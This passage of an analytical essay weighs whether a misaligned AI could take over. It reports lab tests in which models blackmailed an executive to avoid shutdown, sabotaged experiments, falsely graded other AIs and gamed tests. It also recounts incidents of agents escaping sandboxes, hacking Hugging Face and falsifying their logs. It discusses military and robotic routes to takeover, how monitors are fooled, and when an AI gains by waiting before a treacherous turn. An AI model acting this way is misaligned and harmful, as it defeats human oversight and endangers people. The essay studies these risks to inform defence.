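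The AIs may also have only been playing along with a test. When the researchers told Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real, it blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests that it took the threat more seriously when it thought somebody would suffer from it, although the beliefs an AI writes down may not drive its behaviour.

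Some of the AIs were bad at blackmail. One wrote to Kyle's wife, and another told the whole company about the affair. Schelling would have called this a waste, since the power to hurt works best when the blackmailer holds it in reserve.

Even the competent threats might have failed. Opus 4 told Kyle to cancel the shutdown or his wife and the board would receive the evidence. But Kyle was in charge of the shutdown, and he could have tried to cut off the AI's email before it sent anything. To prevent that, the AI would have had to arrange for the evidence to go out automatically unless Kyle gave in, and make him believe that it had. Schelling calls this leaving the other side the "last clear chance" to avoid the damage. If Kyle did cancel, he would know that his company was running an AI that blackmails people, giving him a strong reason to plan a quieter shutdown soon afterwards. The 96% figure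 counts how often the AI attempted blackmail. No real executive had to decide how to respond, and nobody has measured how often such threats would work.

### Learning from science fiction

Anthropic later investigated why its models had behaved like this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the behaviour mainly to a gap in the safety training. That training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so it had not prepared Claude for a job in which it could send emails by itself. They think Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do, an expectation it had probably learned from science fiction.

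They have some evidence for this. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. Further training on stories about AIs that behave well reduced the misbehaviour, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on such stories and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. But many other well-meaning texts might have had a similar effect, so this doesn't prove that science fiction was the cause.

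When researchers trained Claude on thousands of examples in which it resisted similar temptations, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why it resisted, the rate fell to 3%. Examples in which Claude advised a human facing a moral dilemma worked about as well with a twenty-eighth as much text.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. That is progress, but Haiku 4.5 had trained on very similar scenarios. So had the slightly earlier Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models did. Anthropic admits that its checks cannot yet rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

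If the explanation is right, sceptics can fairly say that the AIs were playing a role and had no will to survive. But Kyle would have received the same email either way. The explanation also matters less for a superintelligence we assume is hostile, because it would use blackmail whenever it expected that to work, whatever it had read.

### The follow-up of 2026

In July 2026 Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, reported what newer models from several companies did in other simulated jobs. They had searched deliberately for bad behaviour and found four kinds:

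- Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on another AI, secretly filled a data file with zeros so that the experiment would do nothing, and reported success. It sabotaged the work covertly in 11 of 20 runs.
- GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a company hide a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors.
- Several Claude models gave other AIs false grades when an honest grade would have trained away a refusal they approved of. Mythos Preview did so 86% of the time, but only 17% of the time when the researchers reversed the consequences.
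- Claude Opus 4.5 came to believe that its company had published a misleading safety result. Unable to write to outsiders itself, it gave a frightened employee the evidence and helped her word a public question about it. Another AI played the employee.

None of these four methods involved a threat. An AI that can quietly change a file doesn't need to threaten the person who looks after the file and risk being reported. So the more work people have already given an AI, the less useful blackmail may be to it.

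Lynch and colleagues also describe a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro helped a human with blackmail. A board member wanted a colleague's vote, and the AI found a confidential personnel note about the colleague's undisclosed relationship with a former subordinate, drafted a veiled threat and called it "entirely deniable". Deniability protects the sender, but a victim who has to guess what the message means may guess wrong or ignore it.

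The follow-up gives another reason not to rely too much on the newer models' good results in the blackmail test. When researchers suppressed the internal signs that Sonnet 4.5 had detected a test, its rate of blackmail in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7%. So at least some of its good behaviour depended on detecting the test.

The nearest thing to a real case is a dispute over matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Early in 2026 a volunteer who maintained it rejected a contribution from an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. He refused, and wrote publicly about what it had done. The agent had no secret it could threaten to reveal and had published its accusations before he could bargain, so we can learn little from his refusal about how people would respond to a competent blackmailer.

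## Whether an AI could take over or build the machines it needs

An AI that has talked or frightened a few hundred people into helping it could still be stopped if a government found out and sent soldiers to its data centre. It would have to beat the soldiers or keep them from coming. Steckler thinks it would have to seize weapons that armies already own, build its own, get the armies to stand down, or do some combination of these.

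### What hacking can reach

The US armed forces have over 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Steckler lists thousands of combat aircraft, hundreds of warships, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, and millions of small arms. Most of this equipment is guarded and offline. As a company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and guns. He writes that even AIs with total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of it.

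Hackers can reach machines that are already operated over a network, but the owners can often take back control by hand. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. In February 2022, an hour before Russia invaded, an attack on the satellite company Viasat disabled tens of thousands of modems, including some that the Ukrainian army relied on, but the army kept fighting. Hacking can deprive soldiers of information and delay them, perhaps at the worst possible moment, but they can still fire a howitzer without a network connection.

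Guards and fences protect equipment better against capture than against destruction. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from lorries that its agents had parked near Russian air bases. American officials estimated that the drones hit about twenty warplanes and destroyed about ten of them. An AI with human helpers might do something similar. But the Ukrainians had spent eighteen months preparing, and Russia still had most of its air force afterwards. Ukraine also had an army to follow up the raid, which an AI would not have.

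### Where armed forces already use AI

In the usual takeover story, armies replace their old equipment with machines that an AI runs, so the AI doesn't have to capture the old equipment. The LessWrong post *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, which Steckler treats as a summary of the field, has the idea in its title. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains that armies might do this because each may come to need AI to defend itself against other armies' AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Cotra thinks that if the AIs on both sides were misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, even if they wanted different things.

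Steckler replies that the American military is very slow to give anything up. Some of its cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack plane in 1986 but was still flying it in 2025. These examples are evidence against robots suddenly replacing tanks and aircraft, but they are weaker evidence about software, which an army can add without scrapping anything.

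Armies are adopting AI quickly. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), NATO announced in August that its Maven Smart System, which helps commanders follow a battle and make decisions, was fully operational. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, describe how an AI at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 drew up alternative plans for a commander to choose from. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, notes that publicly released AI models underpin the Pentagon's systems. He worries about foreign rivals copying these models, but their use also means that if a company unknowingly sold the public a misaligned model, the Pentagon might be using it too.

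Armies are also putting more machines at the front. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* reports that the US military set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in April, and Jacobin has a photo of drones from a battalion that Colombia activated in October 2025. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez that armies don't necessarily want to remove people from decisions. He thinks competition pushes them to do so anyway, because machines react faster.

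For now, though, armies use general-purpose AI mostly at headquarters, to read reports and draft plans. The drones they call "AI-enabled" mostly have human pilots and run much narrower programs. Steckler points out that somebody has to switch on a small attack drone before it can fly, and that crews load the larger ones onto catapults. A misaligned AI at headquarters could therefore fire few weapons by itself, but it could influence which reports a general reads and which plans he considers. For the next few years, it might gain more from advising commanders than from seizing weapons.

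An AI could also do a lot of damage by ceasing to help. The Afghan air force had aircraft and trained pilots in 2021, but it relied on American contractors for maintenance. Once the contractors left, many of the aircraft stopped flying, and the government fell that August. An AI that looked after an army's software and planned its supplies could stop work at a critical moment, or do the work slightly wrong. The company that owned the AI could do the same. If one company got far ahead of the others, Cotra writes, we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". She would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that nobody else falls too far behind.

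Even an AI that commanded a fleet of drones would find it easier to destroy things than to govern people. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, counts the AI-aided bombing of Iran as another failure of strategic air power. The Iranian government only had to survive the bombers, not beat them. An AI that only wanted to keep soldiers away from its data centres might achieve more with drones than the Americans did with bombing, since defending a few buildings is a much smaller job than subduing a country.

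### From five million machines to a billion

If the AI can't take over existing weapons, it could try to build its own, along with the machines to make and repair them. How long this would take depends on how many machines it starts with and how quickly it can build more.

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry group, counted 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, 9% more than the year before. Most are arms that are bolted to the floor and weld or lift the same part all day. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, nearly half of them for moving goods.

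Humanoid robots, which might do a wider range of human jobs, are far rarer. In October 2026 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla had begun early production on a line designed to make a million a year. Palihapitiya (2026) says in *Physical AI* that at that rate the line would match the world's 2025 sales of full-size humanoids in under three days. This implies sales of no more than about 8,200, since a million a year is about 2,740 a day.

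A billion robots is a reasonable estimate of what an AI would need to replace human labour altogether. There are about 3.7 billion workers in the world, and a robot working day and night would put in about four times as many hours as a person with an ordinary job. Going from 5 million robots to 1 billion is a 200-fold increase, which would take about 7.6 doublings.

| Growth in the number of robots | Time per doubling | Time from 5 million to 1 billion |
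|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 (9% a year) | 8 years | 61 years |
| China, 2021 to 2024 | 3 years | 23 years |
| One doubling a year | 1 year | 7.6 years |
| Two doublings a year | 6 months | 3.8 years |

China is the fastest large-scale example of robot growth we have. China Daily (2025) reports that its stock of industrial robots passed 1 million in 2021 and 2 million in 2024. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) says that the government has made robotics central to its industrial plan for 2026 to 2030. Dengi.ua's *1 Billion AI-Powered Robots and a Doubling of the Global Economy* reports Musk's forecast of 100 million to 1 billion humanoids within five years. To reach a billion by then, the number would have to double every eight months, even if every existing industrial robot were counted as a humanoid.

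Industry has managed one doubling a year before. The United States made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years. But those figures are for yearly output, and nearly all the growth came by 1943. The government could also convert car factories and employ millions of people who were willing to work because of the war. A robot build-up at the same speed would have to continue for almost twice as long.

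Economists who expect AI to be very powerful still doubt that the economy will grow like this. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, and find 4% or 5% more reasonable. Their forecast is weaker evidence against a billion robots than it seems, because a small sector can grow very fast without adding much to total growth. Suppose robots start out producing a thousandth of everything, their output doubles every year, and the rest of the economy stands still. They would add 0.1% to the economy in the first year and about 6% in the seventh. Growth would pass 10% only in the eighth, when the build-up was almost complete. The forecast could therefore seem right for most of a decade while robots multiplied fast enough to prove it wrong.

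### Hands, magnets and chips

A billion robots would be of little use to the AI if they couldn't do the work. In *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) compares robot hands with human hands, which can bend in about two dozen ways and have some 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands can bend in as many ways, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but nobody has made sensors that small durable enough for heavy use. A robot must also cope with unexpected events, such as a bolt getting stuck or a child running into the kitchen. Newman warns against judging robots by videos, because a company may film a hundred attempts and show only the one that worked.

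*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says that the most advanced robots can do complicated tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training. One recent model showed some ability to combine skills when it nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, which nobody had trained it to do. Jonathan Hurst of the robot maker Agility Robotics and the AI researcher Yann LeCun both doubt that the methods behind chatbots will work for robots. A superintelligence might find better methods, and it would be a much better robot designer than any human. But it would still have to test its designs, and it takes time to check that a part such as a bearing will last five years.

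Cost is also an obstacle, at least while people are paying for the robots. Palihapitiya cites Anthropic research that found robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of American working time. An AI that relied on companies to buy robots for their own reasons would first have to make them much cheaper.

Some robot parts are much harder to get than the bulk material. If a humanoid weighs about 60 kilograms, a billion of them weigh 60 million tonnes, less than half as much as the cars the world builds in a year. But the motors in most robots contain strong magnets made with rare earths, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. When it restricted exports in April 2025, Musk said that production of Tesla's humanoid had suffered.

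A shortage like this can greatly change the growth calculation. Suppose each robot needs two kilograms of magnets, and robot makers can at first get enough for 10 million robots a year, with supply growing by 20% a year. In eight years they could make 10 million × (1.2⁸ − 1) / 0.2, or about 165 million robots. Making a billion would take almost seventeen years, however fast the factories could expand. These inputs are guesses, and engineers can build motors without rare earths, though they are usually heavier. New mines would help, but a mine has typically taken more than fifteen years to go from discovery to production.

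The worst shortage would probably be of chips. Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, using machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, knows how to build. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, which come from thousands of suppliers. An AI that destroyed or lost this industry could run on existing chips for some years, but each chip that failed would slightly reduce its computing power.

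Human manufacturers design supply chains to make things cheaply in huge numbers, so the complexity of today's industry doesn't show how complicated industry has to be. For example, there are slower and simpler ways to draw circuits on silicon, which no company would use for mass production because they cost too much per chip. An AI with no competitors and plenty of time might use them. Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient industry could be, but it might need a few million robots rather than a billion.

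### The build-up in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, who led the work on AI 2027, acknowledged to Rodriguez that once AI in data centres matches people, the main limit on its influence is its lack of bodies and infrastructure. AI 2027 therefore describes the United States and China opening special economic zones in 2028, where robot factories can skip the usual red tape. The AI company buys and converts car factories, and production rises towards a million robots of various kinds a month.

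Kaveh doubts that an AI could prepare a worldwide attack without getting caught, but this objection doesn't apply to the robots, because the build-up isn't secret. Governments want the factories and fear that the other side will build more. An inspector would find exactly what the owners had declared.

His point that moving so much material takes a long time is a much stronger objection. A steady million robots a month would come to 24 million in two years. If the world's 5 million robots doubled twice a year for the same two years, there would be 80 million. Manufacturing alone employs several hundred million people, and others have to grow their food, drive the lorries and repair the power lines. A superintelligence could organise this work better than we do, but it seems very unlikely that it could do without people by 2030, when it kills them in the scenario.

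The AI might still have won by then, even with people running the mines and power stations. Twenty-four million robots, some of them armed, would outnumber US troops by more than ten to one, and the armies they faced might depend on the same AI for their plans and supplies.

### Hiring people instead

An AI that could direct human workers would hardly need robots at first. Software already tells millions of drivers and warehouse workers where to go next, and most of them have never met the person it acts for. A superintelligence could talk each worker through an unfamiliar job and notice mistakes at once, which might make a new factory productive in weeks instead of months.

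People will build a weapon without knowing what it is. The Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them found out what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima. Young women at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, turned knobs to keep the needles on dials in range, without knowing that they were separating uranium. An AI could divide up its work in the same way, with one firm making motors, another making casings and a third writing software.

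Workers on the Manhattan Project trusted the US government, which had declared war, censored their letters and built them a town. Even so, several people who knew the whole plan passed it on to the Soviet Union. An AI working with a government could copy much of this arrangement. An AI hiding behind a few ordinary companies would have none of that authority, and its plan could be exposed if the people involved shared what they knew.

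Human workers can also go on strike. In March 1920 troops seized Berlin without a fight and declared Wolfgang Kapp head of the German government. But a general strike cut off the city's water, gas and electricity, and civil servants would not carry out Kapp's orders. He gave up after about four days. An AI would be even more exposed to a strike than Kapp was, because it needs electricity to run.

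To strike against an AI, people would have to know that it was in charge and be willing to go without wages and electricity until it gave way. When Germans struck against the Kapp Putsch in 1920, the legitimate government and the trade unions had called the strike, and people knew whom they were striking against. If an AI ruled through the usual companies and ministers, most people would probably keep going to work.

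### Why soldiers stand down

An AI could take over much more easily if nobody fought it. The crudest way to prevent resistance is to fake an order to surrender. In March 2022 hackers put a fake video of Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms on a Ukrainian news site. The fake was poor, and the real Zelensky soon posted a video in response. A perfect fake would fool more people, but soldiers don't usually take orders from the news. Their commanders send orders through channels with codes and call-backs, and an officer who receives an astonishing order will normally try to confirm it.

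The AI would do better with a genuine order from a genuine leader, but soldiers might still refuse to obey it. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha Group to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and because many other soldiers and officials were already wavering, the coup collapsed. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the rest of the chain of command held. The authorities arrested him, other officers took over, and his army went in without him.

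Those soldiers refused to attack, but the AI would want soldiers to do nothing, which is easier to get a frightened man to do. In 2021 the Afghan government's forces numbered about 300,000 on paper. Many units surrendered to the Taliban with hardly a fight, though no one had ordered the army to stand down. Over the preceding year the Taliban had made deals with local commanders and elders, offering safety and sometimes money to those who gave up. Each surrender made the next commander more certain that the government would lose.

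An AI would be well suited to making thousands of private offers like these, but it would have more difficulty recreating the conditions that made them work. The Afghan soldiers had gone unpaid, their American allies were leaving, and their opponents were fellow Afghans who had ruled the country before. A well-paid army with allies would be much less likely to surrender, unless a human president spoke for the AI and the soldiers never learned that they were surrendering to an AI.

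A stand-down also has to be nearly complete. If 99% of a thousand units obeyed, ten could still attack a data centre. Each of Britain's nuclear missile submarines carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and an AI could not change the letter by sending a message.

All of this gets easier for the AI as armies use fewer soldiers. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people stage coups, says in Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* that AIs loyal to one person are especially dangerous once they can fully replace people in critical roles. Robots lack the reasons soldiers have to refuse an order, such as family among the protesters or fear of a court martial. Generals who consider only the savings might replace a million people who could refuse orders with a few programs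 that nobody has properly checked.

### Nuclear threats

To use America's nuclear arsenal as a threat, as Steckler imagines, an AI would have to get past the safeguards that RAND's researchers considered sufficient for now. The weapons need codes to arm them, and at least two officers must act together to launch a missile. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement included no way to verify compliance.

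An AI might not need to control a warhead if it could convince the warhead's owners they were under attack. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. As Rodriguez recounts, Scharre asks whether an AI in Petrov's place would have made the same judgement. A misaligned AI might make whatever judgement suited it, and an AI that prepared the evidence for a human officer could make a false alarm more convincing.

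Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real threat that arose between two nuclear powers. His complaint is fair, but an accidental war differs from a takeover because it could happen without a misaligned AI and would leave nobody in control.

A nuclear war would be close to suicide for an AI that still depended on human industry. The missiles would destroy power stations, ports and chip factories, or at least kill the people who run them. A threat to start such a war would therefore be hard to believe, since the victims would know that the AI had almost as much to lose as they did. The threat would become believable if the AI had nothing left to lose, perhaps because soldiers were about to switch it off, or if it no longer needed anything that a nuclear war would destroy.

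### Why the AI might wait

An AI that needs people has a good reason to put off any open conflict until it needs them less. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success if it acts now, and would have a 60% chance in eight years, when robots could run the power stations. In the meantime it runs a risk *h* every year of losing its opportunity, because its makers retrain it, replace it or find out what it wants. It should wait if

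0.6 × (1 − *h*)⁸ > 0.1,

which is true as long as *h* is below about 20%.

For a particular model, *h* is probably much higher than that. Companies release new models every few months and gradually retire the old ones. A model that wanted something its successors didn't would have to act soon, with poor chances, or give up. Waiting would make sense only if it had a hidden copy somewhere or expected the next models to share its aims. So the first serious attempt might well come from an AI that knows it will probably fail. That attempt could do terrible harm, but it would give people the clearest warning they are ever likely to get.

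A patient AI would give people more time but much less warning. It would have good reason to behave well, help build the robots and let its owners take the credit. People would see the number of robots rising without knowing whether anything was wrong. Most of the increase would also come in the last few years. If the number doubled every year, it would be only 125 million three years before it reached a billion, and a government that had decided to treat 100 million as a warning sign would have a little over three years to act.

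The number of robots is only a rough guide, because most of them might be welding arms. A more useful measure is how long the data centres could keep running if every human worker stayed at home, which at present is probably days or weeks. Data centres typically store enough diesel for a day or two, and the power grid needs people to repair it after storms. It would also help to know how long hospitals, banks and armies could manage if every AI stopped. Today most of them would get by, with a lot of trouble. If a country's armed forces could last only a week without AI and the AI could last a year without people, the country would have lost most of its power to refuse the AI's demands, even if no robot had yet disobeyed an order.

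## Whether defenders could notice and respond in time

As long as an AI depends on people for power and repairs, they can stop it if they find out in time that they need to. After the IRA failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in Brighton in 1984, it warned her that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky every time. An AI with many ways to attack may have the same advantage over defenders. But while it is still hiding, the AI is the one that has to succeed every time, possibly for years, because one mistake could expose it. The defenders' chances therefore depend heavily on whether they recognise such a mistake when they see it.

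### An attacker that can wait

The AI can choose when to strike, and would presumably pick a time when people were busy with something else, such as a war. Defenders can't stay on full alert for twenty years, but they can make their checks unpredictable. Suppose the AI has to do a hundred suspicious things, and its owners examine a random 2% of everything it does. If they recognise every suspicious act they examine, the AI's chance of getting through is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If they recognise only three in ten, its chance rises to about 55%.

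The AI can also look cooperative until it is strong enough that it no longer needs to, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of safety, because a hostile AI would behave well in them too. Much simpler machines have already behaved differently under test. From 2009 Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut the pollution while the test lasted. This went undetected for years, until researchers from West Virginia University measured the exhaust on ordinary roads.

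AI companies can also try to disguise their tests, but this gets harder as models get better at recognising them. Some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in the blackmail test already depended on recognising that it was a test.

Sceptics can reply that AIs won't go from honest to perfectly deceptive overnight, and that those that deceive clumsily will give themselves away first. So far, AIs have given themselves away. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) notes that the AIs in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their logs and written reasoning, although people did not always make good use of it.

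### Eight weeks at OpenAI

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. The test environment was supposed to be sealed, with each agent (a copy of a model working on its own task) isolated from the others. Instead the agents exchanged messages, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's technical report shows that people had five chances to notice that something was wrong.

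| Date | What came to light | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board the agents had set up, and agents going online without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Heavy use by agents had crashed a system that supplied them with software | Staff took the system offline, fixed the faults they found, and resumed testing on 7 July |
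| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised another alarm | The next day OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in and stopped the tests |

About eight weeks passed between the first of these signs and the day OpenAI understood what its agents had done. The agents were much faster, gaining administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines less than 13 hours after first running code on one of them.

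Once the staff understood, they acted quickly too. Within three days they reported shutting down the family of research models behind most of the attack, though on 29 July they had to shut down one more version they had overlooked. This supports the sceptics' point that humans start with all the hard power. A few engineers could stop the agents without a fight once they had decided to, although deciding had taken most of the time.

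The June alarm resembles one in Hawaii in December 1941, when radar operators saw the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor almost an hour before the attack. The officer on duty was expecting American bombers and told them not to worry. OpenAI's on-call staff also had an innocent explanation available, since agents taking a hacking test might be expected to hack. A hostile AI could make sure its actions always had such an explanation.

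People who think defence is hard often argue that a company can fix a fault in every copy of a program overnight, but can't send its staff an update that makes them less trusting or less tired. Training helps little. In a trial with about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, training against scam emails lowered the rate at which people fell for them by only 1.7%.

Changing the job so that an ordinary mistake does less harm works better. Google began requiring its staff to log in with small physical keys in 2017. A year later it said that nobody had stolen the login of any of its more than 85,000 employees by tricking them. AI companies can do something similar by using monitoring systems instead of relying on a tired person to notice trouble. In another OpenAI case, which Rein cites, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three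 minutes later. That is much faster than eight weeks, but it took another two and a half hours for anyone to stop the agent.

### A conspiracy of copies

A big plot, like large-scale blackmail, is hard to keep secret because any one of the many people involved could give it away. If each of 1,200 human conspirators had only a 1% chance of doing so, all of them would keep quiet about once in 170,000 attempts. Sceptics reasonably expect a large AI plot to leak as well.

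The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a rough test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 active on the message board during its main part soon joined in.

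The agents wanted to cheat in the test. Many had tasks they could not complete by permitted means, and they hoped that data from Hugging Face would show them how to fool the program that marked their work. Some risked failing their own tasks so that the others would learn something. An agent that called itself PHASEONE handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for the risky experiments.

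The calculation for human conspirators assumes that each decides independently. Copies of the same two models hardly do, because if one copy sees no reason to tell a human, the next probably won't either. Defenders therefore can't count on informers, but they can still look for what a large group uses, such as computing power, money and network traffic. The crash in early July, for example, happened because the agents had overloaded the system they were using.

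These agents made little effort to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents meant to deceive the marking program, but a human investigator would have been reading the same records.

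Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. She wrote afterwards that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full takeover. She thinks that by early 2027 AIs could probably keep copies of themselves running inside a company without its knowledge. They might then bring newer models into the group and weaken the company's monitoring, while the company handed them more of its work. Her forecast depends on AIs trying to hide and managing to do so for months. The July agents had no such plan, and most of their runs ended within days.

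### AIs that watch AIs

Anthropic began to look for similar cases only after OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. It searched about 141,000 records of its hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into outside organisations' systems without permission. The earliest dated from April, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*.

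In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a batch that its search had missed. These records showed a fourth incident, from January, which nobody at the company had noticed for about seven months. According to Anthropic's fuller assessment, the testers had told Claude in all four cases that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access. Claude did not try to hide what it had done, and nobody else had concealed the evidence of the January incident, which was in the company's own files.

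Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. One person spending two minutes on each would have needed about 170 years of full-time work, so defenders can hardly avoid using AI to monitor AI. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring if Claude reviewed the records honestly, but a misaligned Claude might have left out incidents it didn't want people to find.

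Even an honest monitor can be fooled. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic ran its newer monitoring tools on that case, and those that read the model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness missed it, because the reasoning persuaded them that nothing was real. Tools that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The reasoning had misled people too. In July, Anthropic said that Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. The company later concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that the company had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

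The usual reply is that defenders can use other AIs to watch for attacks. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of attacks. If their misses are independent, together they miss 4%, but if they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they still miss 20%. This is a good reason to have another company's model do some of the monitoring. Companies would then have to let a competitor's AI read their most secret work, or run the competitor's model on their own computers.

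Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model that it ran on its own machines, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thinks the incident is the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to AI models is harming security. The attackers included a model that existed only inside OpenAI. If a company's most capable AI misbehaves, everyone else will have to defend themselves with weaker models, at least for a while. Weaker models may still be good enough, since noticing that money is missing is often easier than stealing it.

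### What a shutdown would cost

OpenAI could switch off its research model with little disruption because the company had never meant to sell it. The other model in the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, was still on sale in late August, with the safeguards in place that had been removed for the test. Switching off an AI that hospitals and banks depended on would cause far more disruption, and would be harder still if the AI had already spread beyond its owner's machines.

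In 2025, Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that they found it possible but extremely difficult, with engineered disease a bigger threat than nuclear war. According to Vermeer's own account in Scientific American, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that could cause it, get people to help while hiding its actions, and be able to survive without humans. An AI seeking only control would not need to aim at extinction or survive without humans.

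In a later paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) supposed that nobody had stopped the AI in time and that it was running on computers all over the world. He examined three extreme measures that a government could in principle take alone and at short notice: shutting down the internet, setting off nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics, and releasing specialised AIs to fight the rogue one.

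Egypt's government shut down almost all of the country's internet for five days in 2011, at a direct cost the OECD put at about $90 million. It could do so because a handful of companies provided nearly all the connections. The worldwide internet consists of more than 70,000 separately run networks, joined by hundreds of undersea cables and many routes over land. According to 112.ua's summary of Vermeer's paper, the number of cables and spare routes could make disconnection practically impossible. Even a successful shutdown would only stop copies of the AI from communicating, not delete them. They could keep running wherever they had power, and somebody would have to check the machines before reconnecting them.

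Nobody knows what a worldwide shutdown would cost, but a small accident in July 2024 gives some idea. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, fewer than 1% of those in use. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and the insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. An internet shutdown that halved the world's economic output would cost something like $150 billion a day, and people would soon run short of food and medicine.

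A nuclear explosion at high altitude sends out a pulse that can damage electrical equipment over a huge area. In 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific, and streetlights went out in Hawaii, about 900 miles away. A pulse strong enough to wreck data centres would also wreck power grids, including large transformers that can take years to replace. Well-shielded computers might still work after the local water supply had failed. Using such a pulse against an AI would make sense only if the AI depended on electrical equipment more than people did, and for now it would probably harm people more.

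A specialised AI would do less physical damage, but one good enough to hunt down a superintelligence might be as hard to control as its target. Even simple programs of this sort have gone wrong. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that spread from computer to computer, removed a harmful worm called Blaster, and tried to repair the fault that had let Blaster in. Welchia produced so much traffic that it disrupted the US Navy's network and Air Canada's check-in desks.

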